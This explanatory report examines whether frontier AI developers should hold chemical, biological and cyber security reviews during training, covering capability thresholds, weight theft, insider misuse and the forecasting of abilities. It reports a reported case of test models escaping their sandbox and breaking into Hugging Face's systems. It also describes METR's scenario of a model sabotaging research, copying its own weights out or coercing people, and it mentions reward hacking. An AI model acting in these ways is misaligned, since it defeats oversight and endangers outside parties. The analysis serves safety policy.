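# Chemical, biological and cyber risks as grounds for security reviews during AI training

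## What happens to a model before launch, and where could a security review take place?

Developers of advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, mostly shortly before launch, when people outside the company first get access. By then, employees have already run the model and connected it to other software, and its files have sat on servers that a thief might reach. A security review during training would cover this earlier period. Work on the model could continue only after someone had examined which of its abilities could contribute to chemical, biological or cyber attacks, how well the company protects the model's files, and what the model can reach from inside the company's computers.

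In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to assess risks before deployment "and, as appropriate, before and during training", according to the text reproduced in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison of company policies by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Under the words "as appropriate", each company could decide when to do the earlier checks.

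### From pretraining to launch

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which change during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model or train it further, for instance so that it stops refusing requests. During training, the developer periodically saves copies, called checkpoints, which staff can test before training ends. Outsiders sometimes test them too. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, more than 100 external testers worked for several months with snapshots from different stages of training, according to the company's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

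The first and usually longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of data, much of it text and computer code. The resulting model can continue a passage on almost any subject in the data, including chemistry and software, but it follows instructions unreliably. Normally only the developer's own staff and systems can use it. The developer has not yet trained it to refuse anything, so protection at this stage depends on the security around the weights and the rules on which employees may run them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, delayed the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to strengthen the safeguards around its weights, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

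Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks, and the training software adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Many of these tasks involve writing and running programs, so the model now takes actions on real computers. Containment, meaning the technical limits on what a model can reach during training and testing, therefore begins to matter. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies most on sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) and monitoring at this stage, because it cannot yet count on alignment, meaning the model's tendency to behave as its developers intend. OpenAI now holds that frontier training should run without live internet access.

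OpenAI tightened these controls after models it was testing in July 2026 escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do.

Safeguard training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. The developer also builds classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. The order varies, and this work often overlaps with reinforcement learning, so a checkpoint can be very capable before it has learned to refuse. OpenAI notes in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training. Refusals are built into the weights,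 so a thief who copies the weights gets them too, though further training can weaken them. Classifiers run on the developer's servers, so the stolen copy runs without them.

In internal deployment, the developer's own staff or systems use the model for practical work before launch, or without any launch. The model often gains much wider access at this stage. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news account of OpenAI's November post, reports that OpenAI employees can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. Protection then depends more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring. A few outsiders may also be involved. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that give independent evaluators access to checkpoints and some unreleased models.

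At launch, the public gets access to the model with all its product safeguards in place. Unless the developer publishes the weights, customers send requests to its servers and never get a copy of the model. A dangerous ability therefore does not necessarily rule out a launch. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra to ordinary paying subscribers in October 2026, although the model met the company's highest threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI relied on protections built for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. A checkpoint with the same ability but without those protections would pose a different risk, and pre-launch testing of the finished product provides little evidence about that checkpoint.

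### Testing for a dangerous ability

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The evaluation has to separate a model's abilities from its tendency to refuse, as a small experiment in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* shows. The researchers first tested four models' knowledge of potentially dangerous chemistry with harmless-looking questions. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70 to 75% correctly. The researchers then turned the questions into requests an attacker might make. GPT-4o complied with half of these requests, and o1 complied with fewer than 15%.

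To an ordinary user, then, o1 looked much safer than the other model, though it contained about as much knowledge. A thief who stole the weights of both would care mainly about that knowledge. Both models are now old, and the researchers used the harmless questions as a stand-in because they had no access to versions without safeguards. A developer can measure a model's abilities more directly by testing a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training.

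That method is itself risky, because a test reveals the most when the model has the fewest safeguards. The models that broke into Hugging Face were undergoing such a test. OpenAI writes in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that they were running "with reduced safeguards to allow for full testing of cyber risks".

Even with its refusals removed, a model may fail a test because the tester wrote poor instructions or gave it no suitable software. Testers therefore try to get the model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training, which is called elicitation. If they do this poorly, they may wrongly conclude that the model lacks a dangerous capability, which a determined attacker could later draw out.

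For chemical and biological weapons, evaluators also assess uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with other available means. The result depends heavily on what the model is compared with. OpenAI's threshold for helping novices compares the model with the tools of 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses, as an example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A new model can count as dangerous against such a baseline even if it adds little to what other models of 2026 already offer. Such a baseline seems right for a developer deciding how well to guard its own model, but "uplift" can mean different things in different studies.

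A capability threshold turns these measurements into a rule. It is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which stronger protections become necessary.

### The three hazards and their thresholds

A model would mostly contribute knowledge and planning to a chemical or biological attack, such as expert advice, help with choosing an approach, and help when laboratory work goes wrong. A person would still have to get the materials and do the physical work, unless someone had connected the model to laboratory equipment. Developers tend to treat chemical and biological weapons together, although they differ in important ways. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the results as indicators for both. Its ratings are therefore weaker evidence about chemical weapons than the joint label suggests.

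A model could contribute to cyber attacks by finding flaws in software and exploiting them, which means using them to get access or control that the owner did not intend. A flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about is called a zero-day. Cyber attacks need no laboratory or materials, so a model with ordinary programming tools could carry out a whole attack, possibly against the computers on which it is being trained. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the company's own infrastructure, along with military and industrial systems, among the targets that a model at the highest cyber level might hack.

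The *Preparedness Framework* also defines the levels High and Critical. The chemical and biological levels known as CB-1 and CB-2 come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version). CB-1 concerns known kinds of weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel ones.

| Level | What the model could do | Protections the developer attaches to it |
|---|---|---|
| High, biological and chemical | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to people with a basic relevant technical background, so that they can create known threats | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before launch |
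| Critical, biological and chemical | Enable an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or, through connected equipment, complete all the engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat with no human involved | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security |
| High, cyber | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale operations, by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before launch; safeguards against a misaligned model for large-scale internal deployment |
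| Critical, cyber | Find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human involved, or devise and execute new attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security |
| CB-1 | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Classifiers, access controls, continual testing of the safeguards, security controls |
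| CB-2 | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits novel weapons, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy one | Protections at least as strong as for CB-1, over a wider range of uses |

OpenAI's two levels, High and Critical, differ in when safeguards are required as well as in severity. At High, safeguards against misuse aren't required until launch, although security controls apply during development. High also has a condition on internal deployment for cyber risks but not for biological and chemical ones. This fits the difference between the hazards, since a model that can attack computers could do harm from inside the company with no outside user. At Critical, the company must have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* names GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, as its first model at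 the Critical cyber level.

Anthropic's planned measures for CB-1 and CB-2 include no comparable halt. The company reasons that risk depends on what all developers do, and that if one paused alone, those with the weakest protections might set the pace. It therefore separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally.

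Companies also rewrite their thresholds. The first version of OpenAI's framework set the Critical cyber level at zero-day exploits "across all software projects", a standard that perhaps no system could meet. The current wording, from April 2025, requires such exploits in many hardened critical systems. In August 2026 OpenAI announced another rewrite, though it was still applying the April 2025 version in late October. Anthropic changed its CB-2 threshold in May 2026. The older text covered assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, and the newer text covers replacing a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on a plain reading, replacing one of a few hundred such specialists is harder than assisting a team. A finding that a model falls short of CB-2 may therefore mean something different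 before and after the change.

### Four places for a review

The earliest review could take place before a training run starts. There would be no new model to test, so reviewers would have to work from forecasts, results for earlier models, and an inspection of the security and containment that the new model will need. Mathur reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation to require a risk assessment at this stage and another before internal deployment, with regulators able to block either the training run or the deployment.

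During the run, reviewers could test checkpoints and decide whether training should continue. OpenAI took a similar position in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a specified activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and admits that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

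A third opportunity for a security review comes before internal deployment, when the model is about to move from its sandbox to the company's working systems. OpenAI now requires a safety review at this point and another before public release.

The familiar review is the one before launch. Its advantage is that the model is as complete as it will be, the safeguards are in place, and evaluators can test roughly what customers will get. The three earlier reviews take time and examine an unfinished model, so whether they are worthwhile depends on what they would catch that the review before launch cannot. They may add very little if dangerous abilities appear only at the very end of training, or if theft, staff misuse and harmful action by the model itself are very unlikely before launch. Their value could also differ between chemical weapons and cyber attacks.

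## How could a model that has not been launched cause harm?

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, describes three ways a model could hurt people while only its developer has it, and uses them to argue against relying on tests before launch. Whether an earlier review would catch anything depends on how the harm would happen.

METR compares AI with cars, toys and medical devices. Crash tests, choking tests and clinical trials mostly protect the customer, and they can wait until shortly before sale because an unsold car endangers hardly anyone. Testing before launch would suit AI just as well if most of the danger came from malicious customers or very wide use.

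METR argues that merely possessing a powerful model, or using it inside the company, can endanger the public. Someone could steal the weights, or the developer's methods for building such models, and use them to do harm. Employees could misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. The model could also pursue goals that nobody intended. It might sabotage research, copy its own weights to computers outside the company's control, or persuade or coerce people into helping it, and some of this could happen during training. Testing a model just before launch does little about theft, and it comes too late if an employee or the model has already done damage. METR therefore wants developers to test earlier, at least before widespread internal use, and to forecast a model's abilities before they train it.

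METR adds in a footnote that training is "much less reversible" than use. A company can end the harm from public or staff use of a model by withdrawing access, but stopping training leaves the weights on its servers, where a thief can still take them. The claim is slightly overstated, since a developer could delete every copy. But deletion would throw away a very large investment, so a developer is unlikely to do it on suspicion alone. Once a thief has a copy, the developer can't get it back.

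METR accepts that launch tests can prevent many harms, such as customers using a model for cybercrime or the mass spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, and it calls these tests likely necessary. The disagreement is about whether they are enough.

### The three routes for each hazard

METR wrote about powerful AI in general. Its three routes look quite different for chemical, biological and cyber attacks.

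| Hazard | Theft of the weights | Misuse by an insider | The model acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | The thief gets expert advice and can remove the refusals, but still needs materials and has to do the physical work | An employee could question a version without refusals, and would face the same physical obstacles | Possible only if the model controls laboratory equipment or gets a person to help |
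| Biological | The thief gets the same kind of help and still needs laboratory skill; a contagious agent could spread far beyond the first victims | An employee with biological training could be especially dangerous, because the model would supply only what that person lacks | Possible only if the model controls laboratory equipment or gets a person to help |
| Cyber | The thief can run attacks from any sufficiently powerful computers, without materials or a laboratory | An employee could direct attacks using the company's own computing power | The model can attack from the computers on which it is running |

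For chemical and biological weapons, the argument depends almost entirely on theft and insiders. The third route remains slightly possible given METR's remark about persuasion, since a model could in principle recruit a person, but several other things would also have to go wrong. If a current model would give a would-be attacker very little help, stealing it early would add very little risk.

Cyber attacks don't need a malicious person, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Cyber risk can therefore justify security reviews during training even if the developer's security against thieves is perfect and all its employees are honest.

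### Theft of the weights

Training a leading model takes far more money, data and expertise than running a stolen one. In a study of how to protect model weights, the American research organization RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who stole the weights of such a model would need only enough computers to run it and knowledge of its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. It might be possible to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

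*AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could also pass a stolen model on to others with its safeguards removed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that thieves wouldn't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that push a developer towards caution.

RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. They collected 38 attack methods in nine categories, including software flaws, bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated which attackers could use each. From this they defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each corresponding to the class of attacker it should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions of these attackers, including the size of a typical operation.

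| Level | Attackers it should stop | Upper size of their operation | Some of the protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login; the standard protections of commercial data centers |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers; a log of every sensitive interaction |
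| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources but significant access | Few people with access; software that makes the weights hard to copy; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million | Isolated storage; hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
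| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

RAND's security levels SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much priority an attacking state gives to stealing the model's weights. According to RAND, the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop, but only a handful that call for SL5. A developer at SL4 is therefore assuming that its model isn't among a major state's few highest priorities. That assumption may be wrong for a model with unprecedented cyber abilities.

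RAND considered training and internal use as well as public launch, so its security levels apply to unfinished models. In 2024 it said that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible", partly because some of the necessary equipment didn't exist. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design for a purpose-built SL5 facility, with limited connectivity and fixed software among its constraints. But the facility is designed for running trained models, and fixed software would be much harder to work with during training, when researchers keep changing the software.

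RAND's experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed deeply about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system, even at SL5, would seriously hinder the most capable states.

#### Where developers stand

There is little public evidence about how well developers guard their weights. In a May 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working towards SL5, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3 (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). She thought the most advanced might be starting on some of SL4, and that some were much further behind. She noted that this was her own estimate and that companies don't publish this information. She also said that some developers still kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops. The estimate is well over a year old, and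 security may have improved since.

Companies' published commitments are a second source, though they describe intentions. In the version of its policy that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined, Anthropic aimed to be highly protected against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and states using broad, untargeted methods. The standard did not cover states that targeted Anthropic specifically, and was close to SL3 on RAND's scale. ailabwatch, a blog that follows AI companies' safety policies, found that Google DeepMind recommended levels between SL2 and SL4, depending on a model's abilities, and that OpenAI didn't say which attackers its standard should stop. These companies have some of the more detailed policies, while the *International AI Safety Report* notes that other developers have made no public security commitments.

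Anthropic's more recent decision to delay its next pretraining run suggests that the company did not consider its existing protection of the weights good enough for that model, but it doesn't show what level of protection the company had reached.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no publicly confirmed case of model weight theft as of December 2025. RAND had already counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. The two statements are compatible if leaks don't count as thefts, but neither a leaked model nor a stolen one can be recalled.

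The absence of known thefts is only mildly reassuring, because a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep it secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

There is also slight evidence that some interested parties don't have the weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on answers from another company's model. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to three US agencies, six China-based firms distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale. Firms that already had those models' weights would have had less need to do this. The campaigns do, however, show a strong motive to copy American models.

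#### Is theft before launch any worse?

The risk of theft continues after launch, which weakens METR's argument somewhat. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) judges that a model in internal use is likely no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. Distillation through a public service becomes possible only at launch. If a company uses a model internally for a few weeks and then offers it to customers for a year, most of the opportunity for theft comes after launch.

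Early theft has its own dangers, however. The developer may not yet have measured what the model can do, and so may be guarding it too lightly. The people who would have to defend themselves against the model may not know that it exists. METR objects to developing models in secret for this reason, though it concedes that secrecy gives some protection against thieves. A developer may also keep its most capable model inside the company for a long time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) mainly considers a developer that is close to fully automating AI research and could gain more from using a model internally than from selling access to it. A review tied to launch might never cover such a model.

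METR also mentions the theft of algorithmic secrets, the techniques that make training more efficient. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a rival could save years of work by stealing them. An employee can give away such a technique in a conversation. Testing a checkpoint for dangerous abilities would do little to prevent this theft, which is a problem of personnel and information security.

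### Misuse by insiders

An insider could help someone steal the model's weights or could use the model directly, and these threats call for different defenses. RAND's security levels are about preventing copying, but an employee can ask an unreleased model for help with a weapon without copying anything. A company could reach SL5 and still give a dangerous employee all the access they need, unless it also restricts and monitors what its staff do with the model.

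Insiders are a weak point even in defenses against copying. SL2, the security level Thiergart thought most leading developers were just completing, doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. Anthropic's older standard covered "internal employees" but made an exception for those who could request access to systems that process the weights. ailabwatch objects that this exception probably applies to many people, and that outside hackers can often take over an insider's account, which would let them exploit the same gap.

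The public cases are only partial parallels. Thiergart mentions a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design, which was theft of information rather than misuse of a model. In April 2026, a small group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber abilities that Anthropic had made available only to selected organizations. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used previously leaked information to guess where the model was located. The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyber attacks. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic had found no evidence of effects on its core systems.

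The group gained access to the model through a supplier, without obtaining its weights. This makes it plausible that the wrong person could also reach a model before launch. But neither case involved an employee using an unreleased model to prepare an attack. For now, the argument for insider risk rests on the general observation that large organizations sometimes employ people who do harm, and on how much a model could add to what such a person can already do.

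### Would better security be enough?

A skeptic could accept everything so far and still see no need for capability reviews, because theft and employee access are both security problems. If developers guarded every advanced model as though it were dangerous, they wouldn't have to find out which ones are. METR's own recommendations are partly in line with this approach, since it wants developers to secure their weights before they build even more powerful models. RAND also mentions the possibility of applying strong security measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed.

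The usual reply is that stronger security is expensive and slows development. RAND found that cost and effort rise significantly with each security level (SL). SL4 requires substantial sacrifices in productivity and convenience, and SL5 requires companies to rethink how they build data centers, with some of the work taking years. ailabwatch expects SL5 to slow development so much that a company adopting it alone would fall behind its competitors. Hardly any developer will accept these burdens for every model, so developers need grounds for thinking that a particular model warrants them. Those grounds have to come from measuring or forecasting what the model can do.

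This reply is weak for the lower security levels, and the skeptic is right wherever security is a small burden relative to the possible harm. In their work on protecting algorithms, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that the first two levels add little burden and that an ordinary company can probably still achieve the third. Developers of advanced models should probably have protections of this kind whatever their tests show.

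For SL4 and SL5 the reply is much stronger, but timing is a problem. ailabwatch argues that a company can't switch to SL5 whenever it needs to, and that preparing for it in less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. If a review halfway through training finds an unexpected ability to help with biological weapons, the developer can pause the run, cut the number of people with access, or delete the checkpoint, but it can't build a new data center in a week. An assessment meant to guide the most expensive security would therefore have to be a forecast made before training. A review during training would mainly serve to check that forecast and, if it was wrong, to decide whether to continue.

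The disagreement among RAND's experts also affects the argument from theft. If SL3 holds off everyone, developers could apply it to all their advanced models, and theft would give little reason to test checkpoints. If no defense can stop a determined major state, better security can't fully replace a review, because the developer has to decide whether those weights should exist at all. The argument is strongest somewhere between these extremes or at the pessimistic end. Nobody outside the intelligence services seems well placed to say which view is correct.

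Improving security alone works least well when the threat is the model itself. A sandbox that contains today's model may not contain one that is better at hacking. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* treats misaligned models as a distinct kind of insider threat and says that defenses against hostile states overlap substantially with those needed against such models, but the current version contains no measures specifically for them. A developer could isolate every model as strictly as possible, but then the models couldn't work on the company's code and internal systems, as employees want them to. Somebody has to judge how much access is safe, which depends on the model's cyber ability. Before the Hugging Face break-in, a more accurate estimate of the model's abilities would have given OpenAI a reason to monitor it.

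The argument for reviewing capabilities during training is more direct for cyber attacks than for chemical and biological ones. A developer could do a lot to address chemical and biological risks with ordinary security, strict rules for staff, and a forecast made before the training run.

### The comparison with pathogens and nuclear technology

Researchers who study dangerous pathogens and developers of nuclear technology have to take strong security measures long before anyone deploys the results. METR thinks the same should hold for AI that could automate AI research or help build advanced biological weapons.

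A laboratory that stores a deadly virus is a good analogy for how a model can be dangerous before it has any customers. Everyone would expect the laboratory to control access to the virus before selling it. With both the virus and model weights, theft, a bad employee or an accident can harm people who never dealt with the organization holding them, and the harm may be impossible to undo.

The comparison with pathogens and uranium works less well as a guide to what developers should do. A laboratory usually knows which pathogen it is handling, so it can choose one of four biosafety levels to match the hazard before work starts. An AI developer starts a training run without knowing exactly what the model will be able to do, and may have to test it to find out. Someone who steals weights, unlike someone who steals uranium, takes a copy and leaves the original in place, so an inventory won't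 reveal the theft. However, the weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and RAND considers this size an advantage for the defender, who can watch for large transfers or limit them.

A general AI model also differs from weapons-grade material in that most of its uses are harmless. Restrictions that seem reasonable for such material could be very expensive for a product that also writes emails and corrects computer code. RAND, in a study of how the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors enforce security standards, lists proportionality among the principles that should guide rules for AI. If security should be proportionate to the danger, the analogy gives some support to capability reviews as well as to locks and guards. But a laboratory can often look up how dangerous its material is, whereas a developer has to predict a model's abilities or discover them during training.

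## When do dangerous capabilities appear during training, and can they be predicted?

Models become more capable during training. A model starts with random weights, unable to do anything useful, and months later it can write software. People often conflate this general improvement with the stronger claim that particular abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably.

If abilities grow steadily, a developer can forecast them and schedule security reviews to match. If they appear suddenly, a forecast made before training is unreliable, and so is a review held just before the jump.

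A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, and it falls along a smooth curve as developers add computation and data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, explains that developers can forecast the overall loss before training, but can't forecast individual abilities the same way because those can change abruptly. A reviewer can't tell from the loss alone whether a model can break into a company's network.

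### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected test results from several families of models. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. On simple arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero as training computation rose by several orders of magnitude, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² training operations. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at about 10²³.

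An example from Wei and colleagues shows how experts can misread a failure. Given a single worked example, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be to blame. Google's PaLM later succeeded with a broadly similar design and about eight times as much computation. Wei and colleagues warned that risks could emerge in the same way as useful abilities.

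However, these graphs compare finished models of different sizes, whereas a review during training compares earlier and later checkpoints of one model. The amount of computation used in training was also an imperfect predictor of ability. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters (weights) beat chance while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data.

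Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came instead from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, a model completes each one with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. The model then completes the task with probability p¹⁰, so when p rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the success rate rises from 11% to 60%.

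| Success rate per step | 10-step task | 32-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3% | 0.001% |
| 80% | 11% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 35% | 3% |
| 95% | 60% | 19% |
| 99% | 90% | 72% |

Someone who saw only the last column would think the model had suddenly learned the task somewhere above 90%. Real steps aren't independent or equally hard, and a model can sometimes recover from a mistake, but the general effect doesn't depend on those details.

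Schaeffer and his co-authors tested whether the way answers are scored can make a skill seem to appear abruptly. They had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. The larger models seemed to acquire the skill abruptly when every digit had to be right, but performance improved smoothly when the same answers were scored by the number of wrong digits. With more test questions, even the small models beat chance, so their earlier scores of zero had partly reflected tests that were too short. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of benchmarks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

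Tests with few attempts can easily miss early signs of danger. A model that completes an attack in 11% of attempts will fail ten in a row about a third of the time.

#### What remained of the claim

Schaeffer and his co-authors did not claim that emergence never happens. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists also thought this work hadn't fully ruled it out. Later research has found evidence both for and against emergence.

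*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) is especially relevant to reviews because it examined intermediate checkpoints. The researchers scored them on two broad knowledge tests, using continuous measures as well as accuracy. All the measures began to improve only once the loss had fallen below a certain level. Since the loss is predictable, a developer could watch for such a threshold, but it would first have to know the threshold for the ability it is worried about.

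Better scoring doesn't make everything predictable, either. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined each step in calculating multiple-choice scores for five model families and twelve benchmarks. On one science test, the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer, out of everything it could write, correlated strongly with training computation (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when they compared the correct answer only with the other listed options, and fell further when they converted the result into right or wrong. The probability a model assigns to the right answer can rise and the model can still get the question wrong, because the probability of a particular wrong answer has risen faster, so a good forecast has to predict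 both.

Some abrupt changes also look real. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures shifted abruptly at the same time during training, which all-or-nothing scoring can't explain. The models were small, so it is unclear how much this applies to a leading model's ability to carry out cyber attacks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview from October, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

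The critics seem to be right about many of the famous examples, but this is only partly reassuring because an attack is often all-or-nothing. Someone who completes nine of the ten steps needed to take over a network may gain very little until they complete the tenth. The number of successful attacks could therefore rise sharply even if the underlying skill grew smoothly. The practical lesson from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo is that reviewers should measure the separate steps as well as the final outcome, because progress on the steps may give early warning of a rise in successful attacks.

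### Forecasting a model's abilities

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tried to predict difficult abilities from ordinary benchmarks. They gathered the scores of 77 models from 21 families on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Three underlying factors explained about 97% of the variation between models, and the first, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80%.

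Their method has two parts. Within a family of models, each factor S rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation C:

S ≈ θ · log(C) + ν

The values of θ and ν differ between model families because some developers get more ability from the same computation. The score on a harder task follows an S-shaped curve in these factors, flat at first, then steep, then flat again. The steep part can look like a sudden jump if only a few models have been tested.

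In their standard test, the researchers fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and predicted the results of 30 stronger ones. The predictions were accurate on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, although for the two arithmetic tasks the researchers had to fit the curves to even weaker models to make prediction hard enough. They also published their formulas in advance, and the predictions held up for later models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, a model that takes a series of actions with software tools.

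This is good evidence that many abilities are predictable, at least when weaker models already do slightly better than chance. A developer could use its own earlier models to estimate θ and ν and forecast a new model's abilities before training begins. But the formula assumes that the new model belongs to the same family, and a major change in training methods could break that assumption. None of the tasks tested whether a model could help with weapons.

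#### Forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) extended this work to agents, including their cyber skills, in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They used a model's release date to predict its rating in a public contest where users choose between two models' answers, then used that rating to predict its benchmark scores. On past results, the method's typical error for leading models was about ten percentage points. For January 2026, they forecast scores on Cybench, a set of security exercises, of 55% with a simple setup and 66% with the best available one.

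An error of that size may be acceptable for a government planning its defenses, but it is large for a developer that needs to know whether a particular model will cross a threshold. A release date also contains no information about the model itself, so the method describes the industry's progress better than a training run. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out gains from letting models work for longer.

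Benchmark scores don't directly measure uplift, which matters most for chemical and biological weapons. Measuring uplift properly requires experiments with people, and these can take months. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes to estimate it from cheaper tests:

U ≈ β₁ · BM₁ + β₂ · BM₂ + … + βₙ · BMₙ

U is the uplift, each BM is a benchmark score, and researchers would estimate the weights β from human studies of older models. They would then run a new human study only for spot checks or when the formula predicted that a model would cross a threshold. The method is attractive for reviews during training, where months of delay would be very costly. But it is still a proposal, and the formula's accuracy depends on the quality of the human studies used to fit it. It could also fail if a new model helped people in ways the old benchmarks didn't measure.

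Other researchers try to forecast specific behaviors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites forecasting work by Jones and colleagues (2025) that covers assistance with dangerous chemical synthesis. It also describes a method that uses measurements taken during training to predict reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. The method scored 0.82 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. It would be useful as a warning but is too unreliable to settle whether a training run may continue.

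*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a preprint by one researcher, is the most direct attempt to predict when an ability will appear within a single training run. Howe studied induction, a simple skill in which a model recognizes a sequence it has seen before and continues it the same way. The skill appears abruptly, but an internal component that it depends on forms earlier.
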